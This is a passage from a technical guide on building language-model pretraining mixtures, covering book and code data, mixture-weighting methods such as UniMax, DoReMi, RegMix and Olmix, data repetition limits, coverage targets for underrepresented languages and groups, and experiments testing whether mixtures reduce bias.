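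### Checks before adding a collection

1. Compare the collection with the target and with the existing mixture. If web text is 75% American and the target is 50%, only a collection below 75% will help. Do the same for period, genre and any other property that matters.

2. Have readers check the language labels. Cargnelutti and colleagues detected over a million tokens in each of 230 languages, using a version of the identifier franc, which did poorly in the CommonLID test. Many of the labels for the rarest languages may therefore be wrong.

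3. Look for duplicates within the collection and in the rest of the mixture. Many of the repeated books in BookCorpus had identical file names in different genre folders. Library copies are harder to match because scans of the same book contain different errors. Cargnelutti and colleagues compared fingerprints of the text and identified 41,366 volumes as likely surplus copies.

4. Open the files. Bandy and Vincent found 98 empty ones in BookCorpus and 655 below the 20,000-word minimum, many of them probably cut short.

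5. Measure scanning errors against a clean source. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a corpus of Polish from before 1918 and uses four simple signs of a misread word, such as a digit attached to a letter or a long word without vowels. These signs appeared in 1.83% of the words in scanned books and 0.26% of those in carefully transcribed ones, which suggests a true error rate of about 1.57%. The method misses errors that produce plausible words, and each language needs its own rules. Czech, for example, has ordinary words without vowels, such as *smrt* (death). No document in the Polish corpus was mostly noise, so its developers removed bad lines and kept the rest of the book.

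6. Remove text that isn't part of the book. Luo and colleagues deleted library stamps, catalogue numbers and publishers' addresses. In BookCorpus, a single sentence asking readers to buy their own copy appears 788 times. For the Harvard collection, a cleaned edition already exists. *Institutional Books* (2026) reports that it has 217 billion tokens, about a tenth fewer than the original.

7. Look for offensive material in passages, not whole books. About 1.3% of the sentences in BookCorpus contain a word from the blocklist that Google used for C4, or some 89 sentences per book on average.

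8. Limit how much text comes from any one author, and set separate weights for fiction and nonfiction. If the catalogue doesn't record the genre, a classifier can add it. De la Rosa and colleagues trained one that was right 98% of the time.

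## Adding code

Unlike books, code adds very little of what people have written about each other, yet developers often give it a larger mixing weight than books. *To Code, or Not to Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025) notes that code's share of the training mix rose from 4.5% for Meta's Llama 2 to 17% for Llama 3.

### Why developers train general models on code

One reason to add code to the training data is that people want models to write programs. Another is that code prepares a model to operate other software. To check the weather or book a flight, a model typically writes a short structured message, or *tool call*, full of braces, colons and quoted names. These are common in code and rare in prose. A model trained mostly on prose therefore gives them a low probability at every step of the message, according to *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026).

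Many developers also suspect that training on code improves a model's reasoning in ordinary language, because programs follow strict rules and break problems into steps. The 2024 survey *If LLM Is the Wizard, Then Code Is the Wand* credits training on code with improving models' step-by-step reasoning and their grasp of structured material such as charts and web markup.

Some of the early evidence that training on code improves reasoning was weak. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) reports that a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on text and code did better on most reasoning tasks than text-only models. But Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) point out in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* that the model with code was also trained on more data, about 42 billion tokens against 26.5 billion.

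It isn't clear which property of code would help. For *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained existing models on programming answers in ten languages and on altered copies of them. The alterations included deleting the spaces, giving variables meaningless names and swapping in irrelevant comments. Across 3,331 experiments, damaging the code's structure hurt performance more than damaging its meaning, especially on mathematics and programming tasks. Pseudocode, which describes a program's steps without following any real language's syntax, could work as well as real code. These models had already finished pretraining, so the results may not carry over to a pretraining mixture.

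### Experiments that vary the share of code

Aryabumi and colleagues trained six models with 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each. Code made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% of the data, and the rest was text from which they had removed the main sources of code. With 25% code, the reasoning score was 3.4% higher than with none, and the world-knowledge score was 3.4% lower. Reasoning stayed about as good with up to 75% code, but at 75% the world-knowledge score was 31% lower than with none. The model trained only on code scored 18.3% lower on reasoning and 86% lower on world knowledge than the model trained without it.

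Because the total was fixed at 200 billion tokens, a model with 25% code trained on only 150 billion tokens of text. The reduction in text alone might explain the lost knowledge. The order of training also mattered. A model that started on equal parts code and text, then continued on about 90% text, beat the text-only model by 8.2% on reasoning and about 4% on world knowledge.

Petty and colleagues separated the effect of adding code from the effect of removing text. They mixed C4 with code from GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and trained models with 374 million parameters. In their *competitive* setting, every model saw 132 billion tokens, and code replaced up to 90% of the text. In the *additive* setting, every model saw the same 132 billion tokens of text, and code came on top. If m is the share of code, the total is then

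N = 132 billion / (1 − m)

At 50% code, this comes to 264 billion tokens. They trained five models per mixture, each from a different random starting point, so they could tell real effects from luck better than a study that trained only one model per mixture.

Code helped models turn English sentences into logical formulas. On the harder examples in one test of this, the fitted line rises by about 15 percentage points from 0% to 100% code. Multi-digit arithmetic also improved, though in the competitive setting it peaked at 40% to 50% code. Code lowered scores on turning active sentences into passive ones, working out what a speaker implies, and general knowledge.

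Those scores fell even in the additive setting, where no model had lost any text, so missing text can't be the whole explanation. Petty and colleagues suggest that models learn language less well when ordinary language makes up a smaller proportion of the training data, even if the amount is the same.

Petty and colleagues also tested whether code had only taught the models to close brackets. In general it hadn't, since models trained on more code balanced brackets no better but put the right words in the right places more often. Across the study's many other tasks, code made the results vary more and improved the best ones. In the multiple-choice results they present in detail, the average change was not statistically significant.

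Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) used larger shares of code in *The Magic Correlations*. They trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures, pairing each of three web corpora with each of three sets of proportions.

| Proportions | Web text | Code | Curated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-heavy | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Balanced | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Code-heavy | 25% | 45% | 30% |

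As code increased, the 1-billion-parameter models scored lower on HellaSwag (r = −0.94), which tests choosing how a passage continues. They scored higher on SIQA (r = 0.51), which asks about people's feelings and motives in everyday situations. Fan and colleagues suggest that code lacks descriptions of the physical world but may help with more abstract reasoning.

The correlations don't support much of this explanation. With only nine mixtures, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.67 to be statistically significant, and the SIQA correlation is weaker than that. The paper also gives two HellaSwag correlations for the larger model, −0.94 in the text and −0.80 in a figure caption that lists −0.94 for the smaller model. Both values are strongly negative, so the direction is probably right.

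The bigger problem is that every 10 points of extra code come with 10 points of extra curated text and 20 points less web text. HellaSwag's correlation with web text is therefore +0.94, exactly the reverse of its correlation with code, and the same data would support the conclusion that web text helps.

*daVinci-LLM* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison between two of its mixtures for a later stage of pretraining. Both contained 30% question-and-answer data and 10% Common Crawl text. The mixture with 30% code and 30% science did better overall than the one with 40% code and 20% science, so beyond some point, adding more code is worse than adding more of another demanding subject.

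Code also affects how large a model should be. Training a model takes roughly 6 operations per parameter per training token. With a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, a developer can train 200 million parameters on 5 billion tokens, or 400 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) compared such choices in models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters. Extra parameters helped more with questions that test factual knowledge, while extra data helped more with programming, which the paper used as a stand-in for reasoning.

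To check whether their data mixture had caused knowledge to need larger models than code, Roberts and colleagues varied the share of code from about 11% to over 80% and the share of knowledge-rich text from 22% to 85%. Increasing a skill's share of the data raised the best model size for that skill, but at equal shares, knowledge still needed more parameters than code. They suspect that facts are harder to compress. A developer who chose a model's size by its programming scores would therefore tend to build one too small for facts. Such a model would probably be weakest on rarely mentioned facts, including those about small communities, although Roberts and colleagues didn't test this.

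### Code dilutes a skew without correcting it

None of these gains in ability changes who or what the web text describes. Take 1,000 documents with the political make-up that Ceron and colleagues measured in Dolma 3, so that 38.4 lean left and 21.7 lean right. Now replace a random fifth of them with code that contains no politics. The counts fall to 30.7 and 17.4, but the ratio is 1.77 both before and after. For any mixing weight w given to code,

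(1 − w) · left / ((1 − w) · right) = left / right

The same is true of any two groups that code doesn't mention, such as two languages or two religions. The ratio changes only if the developer removes a larger share of one group's documents than of the other's.

Adding code can leave a small language with less training text. A language that makes up 0.05% of a trillion tokens of web text has 500 million tokens. If code replaces a fifth of the web text, 400 million remain. If a developer adds the code on top instead, the language keeps all 500 million, but the ratio of its text to English text stays the same. Code doesn't rebalance the text about people, so any effect it has on a model's biases must come from what the model learns from the code.

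### Skew within code

Code has its own bias toward English. The keywords of nearly all major programming languages are English words, such as *if* and *return*. Programmers in many countries also write names and comments in English so that others can read them. Code by an Indian programmer may therefore add no Hindi or Tamil to the collection.

Adding code has little effect on a corpus's language balance if comments are a small part of the code. Suppose that 40% of the web text is English, code gets a weight of 20%, and 5% of the code's tokens are comments, all in English. English then makes up (0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.05) / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05), or 40.7%, of the ordinary language.

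The people who write public code are also unrepresentative of the world's population. The United States, India and China have the most developers on GitHub, and most contributors to open-source software are men. People who build training sets then narrow the selection further. *StarCoder* (2023), the report on an open model for programming, describes a collection limited to code under permissive licences. Aryabumi and colleagues used data from the same family and kept the 25 programming languages with the most documents.

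Programs can also contain crude assumptions about people, because programmers write code to sort people into categories. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports examples from Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained further on code from GitHub. When the prompt was the first line of a function named "gender", Codex often completed it with only two possible values. For a function named "race", it usually offered a few mutually exclusive categories. Most of these completions included "White", and several had only "white", "black" and "none".

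### Does code make a model less biased?

There is little direct evidence. None of the pretraining experiments described above set out to measure stereotypes, toxic writing or gaps between languages.

OpenAI's comparison of Codex with GPT-3 comes fairly close to testing whether adding code reduces bias. The company thought code might make the model's comments less prejudiced, since programmers' comments are usually more neutral than web text. It checked the comments in the training data and found that negative, profane and job-related words were no more common near words for gender, race or religion than elsewhere. But when prompts asked about particular groups, Codex showed biases similar to GPT-3's. Both models used "violent" and "terrorist" more often for Islam than for other religions, although Codex's wording was less varied.

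This suggests that a model can keep the biases it learned from ordinary text even after training on a lot of fairly neutral code. The test was limited because it counted which words appeared near each other without considering what the sentences meant, and its prompts explicitly asked the models to describe groups. Codex also learned from ordinary text first and code afterward, so mixing the two from the beginning might work differently.

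The StarCoder developers compared their models with LLaMA-13B, a general language model, and CodeGen, another programming model. The two stereotype tests below measure how often a model prefers a stereotypical sentence to a contrasting one, so 50% is ideal. The toxicity figures are percentages of responses to 10,000 prompts. In the StarCoder column, the CrowS-Pairs result is for StarCoder itself, and the others are for StarCoderBase, a model of the same size.

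| Measure | LLaMA-13B | CodeGen-Multi-16B | StarCoder models, 15.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, stereotype score | 63.4% | 61.3% | 55.5% |
| CrowS-Pairs, stereotype score | 67.8% | 59.1% | 61.9% |
| Toxic, according to a classifier | 0.74% | 0.21% | 0.42% |
| Contains a word from an offensive-word list | 1.43% | 0.82% | 1.12% |

Both programming models did better than LLaMA on every measure. They were nearly as good as LLaMA at choosing meaningful words over irrelevant ones, so poor English doesn't explain their lower stereotype scores. The improvement was uneven across categories. On CrowS-Pairs, StarCoder scored 54.0% for age, compared with LLaMA's 72.4%, but both scored 81.7% for disability.

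These models also differ in their text, size and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of code. Even if code were responsible, the results would apply to models built mainly for programming, whereas a general model with 10% or 20% code is trained on far more web text.

The programs a model writes can also be biased. *Uncovering and Quantifying Social Biases in Code Generation* (2023) compared six models and found that the larger ones wrote better code but showed more social bias, and that Codex showed the most. The bias didn't always run in the expected direction. In one comparison, programs written by a version of InCoder rated white people more negatively than Black people. All six were programming models, so the study doesn't show whether they would have been less biased without training on code.

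There is even less evidence on gaps between languages. Waheed and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which training with code improved structured reasoning in under-resourced languages, but this would narrow the gap with English only if reasoning in English improved less.

A developer could use Petty and colleagues' additive design to test whether adding code affects bias. They would train one model on web text plus code and another on the same web text plus an equal amount of extra web text, then give both the same bias tests. They would need to train each model several times, because the differences may be small.

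## Setting the proportions of the mixture

After collecting a web corpus, books, code and other sources, a developer has to decide what proportion of the training data each will supply. These proportions, called mixture weights, also determine how often the model trains on the same text, because a large weight on a small source means many passes over it.

### Weights set by hand or by formula

OpenAI set GPT-3's weights by judgement, and the developers of the Pile did much the same. A common default is *proportional sampling*, which gives each source a weight equal to its share of the available tokens. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* that this keeps the number of passes over any one source as low as possible. Proportional sampling also reproduces any skew in the collection.

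*Temperature sampling* is a compromise between proportional and equal weights, and developers use it mostly to balance languages. If source i has nᵢ tokens, its weight is

wᵢ = nᵢᵃ / Σⱼ nⱼᵃ

With a = 1 the weights are proportional to dataset size, and with a = 0 they are equal. The temperature is 1/a. Among multilingual models, mBERT used a temperature of 1.43 (a = 0.7), while XLM-R and mT5 used 3.33 (a = 0.3).

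Suppose three languages have 900, 90 and 10 billion tokens. Raising these numbers to the power 0.3 gives 7.70, 3.86 and 2.00 (the units cancel out), so the shares are about 57%, 28% and 15%. The largest language has 90 times as much text as the smallest but gets less than four times as much training. In a run of 1,000 billion tokens, the smallest language accounts for 147 billion tokens but has only 10 billion, so the model trains on the same text almost 15 times.

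Real corpora are far more uneven. In mC4, a multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl, English has over 92,000 times as many characters as Yoruba. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) reports that with a = 0.3 and a trillion training tokens, a model would train on the text in mC4's smallest languages more than 100 times.

UniMax divides the training budget among languages as equally as it can without exceeding a fixed number of passes over any language's data. It starts with the smallest language and divides the remaining budget by the number of languages left. The language gets that equal share, or the capped amount if the share would exceed the cap. UniMax then subtracts this allocation from the budget and moves on to the next smallest language.

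In the example, an equal share would be 333 billion tokens per language, but with a cap of four passes, the smallest language can supply only 40 billion. Splitting the other 960 billion equally would give the two remaining languages 480 billion each. The middle language can supply only 360 billion, so the largest gets the remaining 600 billion.

| Tokens available | Proportional share | Temperature sampling, a = 0.3 | Passes | UniMax, cap of 4 | Passes |
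|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 billion | 90% | 57% | 0.6 | 60% | 0.7 |
| 90 billion | 9% | 28% | 3.2 | 36% | 4 |
| 10 billion | 1% | 15% | 14.7 | 4% | 4 |

Chung and colleagues compared the methods on TyDi QA, a question-answering test in nine languages. Their models with 13 billion parameters averaged 82.2 with proportional sampling, 84.0 with a = 0.3 and 84.4 with UniMax. A large cut to the dominant language can apparently do little harm to its score. Reducing English from almost half of the training text to between 1% and 2% lowered the English score from 79.1 to 78.1, while the Bengali score rose from 83.8 to 89.5. However, Chung and colleagues trained the models further on questions in these languages before testing them, which may have hidden some of the loss in English.

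### What repetition costs

Each repeated pass uses training that could have gone to new text, and it makes the model more likely to memorise private details. Too many passes also cause *overfitting*, where the model keeps improving at predicting the repeated text but gets worse at predicting new text of the same kind. With a = 0.3, Chung and colleagues saw clear overfitting on Yoruba in their 13-billion-parameter model. Their 1.2-billion-parameter model overfitted only when they trained it for longer.

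The damage may spread beyond the repeated source. Chung and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times did as much harm as halving the model's size.

Many developers follow a rule of thumb, from a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, that four passes over the same text are nearly as good as new text. That study repeated the entire dataset, but in a mixture the model also keeps training on new text from the larger sources. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, with over 2,000 training runs on models of up to 805 million parameters. They mixed a small amount of German, French, Swahili, mathematics or other scarce text with plentiful English. The best number of passes over the scarce text was as high as 15 to 20.

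By that standard, the 15 passes in the example might be acceptable. But the researchers chose the number of passes that gave the lowest loss on the scarce source, without counting any harm to the model's English. Their scarce-language datasets also had at most a billion tokens, and larger datasets needed fewer passes.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, found much lower limits. The best number of passes was around five for mathematics and lower for Wikipedia, code and medical text. The difference is probably partly due to the amount of scarce text. Their unique text equalled 2.5% to 10% of the whole run, so each extra pass replaced a lot of web text, whereas in Sedova and colleagues' runs it was often well under 1%. The best number of passes also depended on the kind of text, and was lower for sources with a higher final loss (a correlation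 of −0.94). Li, Gu and colleagues didn't test any languages other than English.

The two studies also seem to disagree about how model size affects tolerance for repetition. With a fixed number of training tokens, a larger model overfits sooner. When Li, Gu and colleagues increased the tokens in proportion to the model's size, as developers usually do, the larger models tolerated slightly more repetition. A repetition limit found with a small model should therefore be safe for a larger one trained on proportionally more tokens.

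Sedova and colleagues describe the declining value of repetition with a formula for *effective data*. If a source has D unique tokens and the model reads them r times, they are worth

D · (1 + r₁ · (1 − exp(−(r − 1) / r₁)))

new tokens, where r₁ depends on the data. If r₁ were 10, for example, 15 passes would be worth 8.5 passes over new text, and no number of passes could be worth more than 11. This part of the formula comes from Muennighoff and colleagues. As *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) points out, their version doesn't cover the overfitting stage, when another pass makes the model worse. Sedova and colleagues add a penalty that increases with the source's weight.

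A developer can also avoid repetition by filtering less strictly. Sedova and colleagues compared the top 1% of a web corpus by quality score, about 26 million tokens, with the top 10%. After 30 billion tokens of training, the lowest loss was 2.80 with the narrow selection and 2.33 with the broad one. For a language with little text, it may therefore be better to keep some mediocre pages than to train on the best ones twenty times. This would also keep text from more of the community's writers in the corpus.

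### Letting small models find the weights

In symbols, the general problem is to find

w* = argmin L(θ(w)), over all possible sets of weights w

where θ(w) is the model that results from training on the mixture w, and L is its loss on a validation set, text kept out of training. Solving this directly would take a full training run for every candidate mixture, so developers try out mixtures on small *proxy models* instead.

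*DoReMi* looks for the sources on which a model still has the most to learn. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, first train a small reference model on default weights. They then train a proxy of the same size while adjusting the weights, with the objective

min over θ, max over w, of Σᵢ wᵢ · (ℓᵢ(θ) − ℓᵢ(reference))

Here ℓᵢ is the average loss per token on source i. The difference in brackets is the *excess loss*, which is how far the proxy's loss is above the reference model's. At each step, the program multiplies every weight by exp(excess loss) and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If two sources start with equal weights and have excess losses of 0.5 and 0.1, their new weights are about 60% and 40%. Each source's final weight is the average of its weights over the whole proxy run.

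Xie and colleagues used proxy models with 280 million parameters to find weights for the different parts of the Pile, then used those weights to train a model with 8 billion parameters. Its average accuracy on five tests was 6.5 percentage points higher than that of a model trained with the default weights, and it reached that model's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. Finding the weights took 8% as much computing as training the final model.

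| Source in the Pile | Default weight | DoReMi weight |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 11.2% | 60.6% |
| OpenWebText2 (another web corpus) | 12.5% | 10.2% |
| English Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| Books (three collections) | 9.2% | 3.6% |
| Code from GitHub | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| Scientific papers (two collections) | 21.2% | 0.8% |

A developer who used DoReMi on the Pile would therefore get much more Common Crawl text and fewer books, the opposite of what advocates of curated data recommend. On the GLaM dataset, however, DoReMi raised books from an equal share of 12.5% to 17%. A lower weight also didn't necessarily make the model worse at predicting a source, since the 8-billion-parameter model trained with DoReMi's weights predicted every source in the Pile better than the one trained with the default weights.

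*RegMix* treats the search as a prediction problem. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, trained 512 very small models, each on a different random mixture of a billion tokens. They fitted a regression that predicts a model's loss from its mixture, used it to score a large number of other mixtures, and averaged the 100 best. In symbols, they chose

w* = argmin f(w), where f(w) is the predicted loss on Common Crawl text

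The regression's ranking of 64 unseen mixtures for models with a billion parameters had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true ranking. The chosen mixture beat all 64. Liu and colleagues report that RegMix matches or exceeds DoReMi with a tenth of the compute. They chose the loss on Common Crawl as the target because it tracked benchmark scores better than the loss on Wikipedia did.

*Data mixing laws* replace the general regression with a specific formula. In the version that Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, adapted from earlier work by Ye and colleagues, the predicted loss on test k is

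fₖ(w) = cₖ + exp(Σⱼ aₖⱼ · wⱼ)

A negative aₖⱼ means that more text from source j lowers the loss on test k. The small models' results determine the constants. Chen, Murray and colleagues compared this formula with five other ways of choosing a mixture, and the formula produced the best model.

*Olmix* is the method that they developed for Olmo 3. It uses one such formula for each of 52 tests of mathematics, code and common-sense question answering, and finds the weights that

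minimise (1/52) · Σₖ fₖ(w) + λ · Σⱼ wⱼ · log(wⱼ / w⁰ⱼ), subject to wⱼ ≤ k · nⱼ / R for every source j

In the limit on the right, k is the maximum number of passes, nⱼ is the number of tokens in source j, and R is the length of the run. The middle term penalizes moving away from the proportional weights w⁰. The penalty helps because the formulas are approximate. Without it, the predicted loss was lower, but the model trained on the resulting mixture was worse.

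For m sources, Chen, Murray and colleagues recommend at least 3(m + 1) proxy runs. With 24 topics, that means 75 runs, each training a model with 30 million parameters on 3 billion tokens. Together, these runs take about 7% of the computing needed to train one of the team's billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens.

They also found a way to update a mixture with fewer runs when the sources change. A developer who adds a book collection to those 24 topics can keep the topics in their existing proportions and treat them as one source. The search then covers only two weights and takes about 9 runs instead of 78. After five such changes to the data, this shortcut gave results 11.6% better than proportional weights, with 74% fewer runs than recalculating all the weights after each change.

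As Chen, Murray and colleagues relaxed the limit on passes over the data, the weight on text about software development rose and the weight on literature fell. They suggest that literature had mainly been a substitute for scarce text that improved test scores more. Developers who choose a mixture by its scores on mathematics and code tests have little reason to include novels.

### Weighting by topic instead of source

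A web corpus covers nearly every subject, so increasing the weight of the whole corpus adds celebrity news along with science. Peng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Topic Models are Data Mixers for Pre-training Language Models*, sorted a corpus with seven sources into 12 topics. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens and compared their average accuracy on nine tests. With random sampling, the average was 43.49%.

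| Method | Weights by source | Weights by topic |
|---|---|---|
| RegMix | 43.89% | 44.39% |
| Temperature sampling | 43.81% | 44.67% |

Topic weights did better both times, but by less than a percentage point. Raising the share of three topics by hand (science, relationships and health) gave 45.23%, more than either formula. The choice of tests may explain some of this, since three of the nine mainly cover science, and adding science text raised the scores on those three the most.

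For bias, the choice of unit matters even more, because no weights can raise a group's share of the mixture above its highest share in any single unit. If the developer makes the web text in a small language a separate unit, that language can have any share that the supply of text allows.

Adjusting the weights of topics won't correct every skew. A developer who raises the weight of "politics" gets more political text with the same balance of left and right. To correct a skew, a developer has to divide the corpus by the attribute that is skewed, in this case political leaning.

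### What the objectives leave out

DoReMi, RegMix and Olmix all minimise a loss on the training sources, held-out web text or benchmark answers. None of their objectives contains a term for stereotypes, viewpoints or the share of any group of people. Any reduction in a model's bias is therefore a side effect, and these methods would be just as likely to choose a mixture that increased bias if it gave a lower loss.

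In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) leave the mixture unchanged and adjust how strongly errors on each source affect the model. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained this way on 240 billion tokens, scored an average of 7.84 percentage points higher on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and code. In their ethics statement, they warn readers not to take the gains as evidence of better safety or fairness, and say they did not evaluate the method's effect on biases in the training data.

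Li, Zhang and colleagues' method could work against a poorly covered language. It multiplies the loss on each source by a number proportional to 1/√loss, so a source with four times the loss of another gets half the multiplier. This makes sense for noisy data, but a model may also have a high loss on a language because it has read very little of it, and the method would then reduce the influence of the little text there is. They didn't test it on languages. Their results show that two models can read identical text and still learn quite different things from it, so a group's share of the tokens doesn't fully determine its influence on the model.

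DoReMi has a similar weakness. It gives more weight to sources where the proxy model's loss is furthest above the reference model's. If the reference model was trained on very little Tamil, it predicts Tamil badly, and the proxy soon matches its loss. The excess loss then falls to zero, so DoReMi may give Tamil a low weight even though the final model needs more of it.

### Adding a coverage target

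UniMax comes closest to having a coverage target, since it is meant to give every language the same amount of training. But this treats speakers unequally, because Icelandic gets as much text as Hindi despite having far fewer speakers. Chung and colleagues suggest exploring a version that counts every speaker equally. As a first step, they calculated each language's representation ratio in mT5's training text, counting only native speakers. The ratios ranged from about one seventh to more than 900, and the most underrepresented languages were Chinese, Punjabi, Yoruba, Bengali and Hindi.

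A developer could add a target for any group to the Olmix problem with one more condition:

Σⱼ wⱼ · pⱼ(g) ≥ t(g) for every group g

The left side is the mixture formula, where pⱼ(g) is the share of group g in source j, and t(g) is the smallest share the developer will accept. Because the condition is a weighted sum and the rest of the Olmix problem is convex (it has no false minimum where a search could get stuck), the same software can still find the exact solution. The developer can also limit ratios. For example, to allow at most c left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, the developer would require Σⱼ wⱼ · (leftⱼ − c · rightⱼ) ≤ 0, where leftⱼ and rightⱼ are the shares of documents in source j that lean left and right.

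The developer can then solve the problem with and without the target and compare the predicted losses. If requiring a 3% share for some language raises the predicted loss by only 0.1%, the target does little harm. Without that comparison, the developer can only guess how much of the model's ability better coverage would sacrifice.

Sometimes no mixture can meet the target. In a run of R tokens, a language with n tokens of text can fill at most k · n / R of the run, where k is the maximum number of passes over that text. Tamil has about 1% of the world's speakers. The refreshed version of mC4 that Chung and colleagues built has 17 billion characters of Tamil, or roughly 4.25 billion tokens at their rate of four characters per token. Four passes over this text would fill 0.17% of a run of 10 trillion tokens. Reaching even 0.5%, half of Tamil's share of speakers, would take about 12 passes,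 and results conflict on whether that much repetition is safe. Newer corpora may contain more Tamil, but the same calculation applies.

The developer could change the penalty instead of requiring a minimum share. Olmix penalises mixtures that differ from the proportional weights w⁰, which pulls the mixture toward the make-up of the collection, including its skew. If w⁰ came from a reference distribution, such as the number of speakers of each language, the penalty would pull the mixture toward that distribution.

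These conditions control the text, not the model's behaviour. To target behaviour, the developer would run a bias test on every proxy model, fit a formula B(w) that predicts the score, and require B(w) to stay below some limit. This might not work well because proxies with 30 million parameters write poorly, so their scores on a stereotype test may be mostly noise or only weakly related to a large model's scores.

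### Common failures

Mixture weights chosen with a proxy model of one size don't always carry over to another. When Xie and colleagues ran DoReMi with a proxy of a billion parameters instead of 280 million, it gave the biggest increase to a different web corpus. Proxies can also be too small to be useful. Chen, Murray and colleagues found that models with a million parameters ranked mixtures much less reliably than models with 15 million. RegMix had reported success with million-parameter models, but they found from its public code that the models were closer to 15 million.

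A short trial can make a high weight on a small source look harmless, because the trial may read that source only once or twice while the full run reads it many times. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) measured the resulting error by mixing 117 million tokens of good Wikipedia articles with web text. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, a trial about a sixteenth as long as the full run underestimated the best web share by 85 percentage points, because it made the Wikipedia articles look far too valuable.

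The remedy is to shrink the source in proportion to the run. The number of passes over a source is T · w / n, where T is the number of training tokens, w is the source's weight and n is its number of unique tokens. Dividing both T and n by 16 leaves the number of passes unchanged. This correction reduced the error to 10 points, but for a tiny model with 30 million parameters it raised the error from 25 points to 55. Developers who could run trials of several lengths also got good results without the correction, by extending the trend to the full run.

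Raising the weight of a language also raises the weight of text mislabelled as that language. Chung and colleagues cite an audit in which only 40% of the documents labelled Marathi in mC4 were well-formed Marathi, and half were in other languages. Doubling the Marathi weight would therefore add more text in other languages than well-formed Marathi. Chung and colleagues labelled more strictly by using a higher confidence threshold, but this removed 86% of the Welsh documents.

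RegMix ranks mixtures by their loss on Common Crawl text, so its validation text has the same skew as the crawl. Suppose a language makes up 0.05% of the validation text, and one mixture lowers the loss on that language by 10%. The overall loss falls by only about 0.005%, which is too small for a regression to detect. If the developer instead averages the loss over 20 languages with equal weight, the same improvement lowers the result by about 0.5%. The validation text for each group should also come from outside the crawl, such as from local newspapers or transcribed speech. Otherwise, the search will favour mixtures that lower the loss on the kind of page the crawler already finds.

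## Testing whether the mixture reduces bias in the model

A mixture can meet its coverage target without making the model less biased, so the developer has to test for bias by training models on different mixtures and comparing them. Published experiments of this kind mostly use small models, and their results don't all agree.

### What a fair comparison needs

The models should differ only in their mixtures. They need the same architecture, tokenizer, number of training tokens and training settings. The comparison between StarCoder and LLaMA didn't meet this condition.

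The developer also has to account for chance. Two runs on the same mixture produce slightly different models because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. A *random seed* is the number that fixes both. To measure how much the results vary by chance, the developer can train several models on each mixture, using the same set of seeds for every mixture.

As in the experiments with code, when the number of training tokens is fixed, adding one source means using less of another, so either change could explain a fall in bias. If the model is trained on the new source several times, the repetition could also affect bias. A good test therefore needs a control mixture with the same amount of repetition but no curated text.

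Finally, the developer should measure several kinds of bias, both in the base model and after further training. A single score can easily miss a bias that the new text has introduced.

### BERT models trained on Common Crawl, Wikipedia or both

The closest published design comes from Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, an older study of small models. They trained twelve versions of BERT, a model that fills in hidden words instead of writing text, at four sizes from 11 million to 110 million parameters. At each size, they trained one model on the English part of CC-100 (a web corpus made from Common Crawl), one on English Wikipedia, and one on both.

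Every model trained for 8,000 steps, and the researchers fixed the shuffling seed so that models of different sizes read the same text. The combined models alternated between a step on web text and a step on Wikipedia, so Wikipedia supplied about half of their training, compared with 3% in GPT-3's mixture.

The researchers used three measures of bias. The first compares pronouns in sentences such as "she is a nurse" and "he is a nurse". For an occupation y, the gap is

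gap(y) = log(p(she) / π(she)) − log(p(he) / π(he))

Here p is the probability of the pronoun in the full sentence, and π is its probability when the occupation is hidden. Dividing by π corrects for the model's general preference for one pronoun. Suppose a model gives "she" a probability of 0.6 and "he" 0.3 in the sentence about a nurse, but 0.2 and 0.6 when the occupation is hidden. The gap is then log 3 − log 0.5, or about 1.8. The gap would be 0 if the occupation made no difference. Ali and colleagues looked at the size of the gap for 28 occupations, regardless of which pronoun it favoured.

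For the second measure, the models completed sentences such as "Muslim people are ..." for about 50 identity groups, and a separate classifier scored how negative the 20 most likely words were. For the third, the researchers *fine-tuned* each model (trained it further on labelled examples of one task) to detect toxic comments. They then calculated how often it wrongly flagged harmless sentences that mentioned each group.

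| Measure | Common Crawl | Both | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment towards identity groups | highest | in between | lowest |
| Pronoun gap as models get larger | seems to shrink | no consistent trend | grows slightly |
| False positives after fine-tuning as models get larger | fall | fall | fall |

The pronoun gap suggests that a curated source can reduce one bias and introduce another. A developer who measured only sentiment would miss the gap and conclude that Wikipedia had made the model less biased.

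The training text plausibly explains both results. Sentences mentioning the identity groups were more negative in CC-100 than in Wikipedia for nearly every group. Male pronouns appeared near "professor" and "teacher" significantly more often in Wikipedia, where most biographies are of men. But female pronouns appeared near "nurse" more often in CC-100, so Wikipedia was not the more stereotyped source for every occupation.

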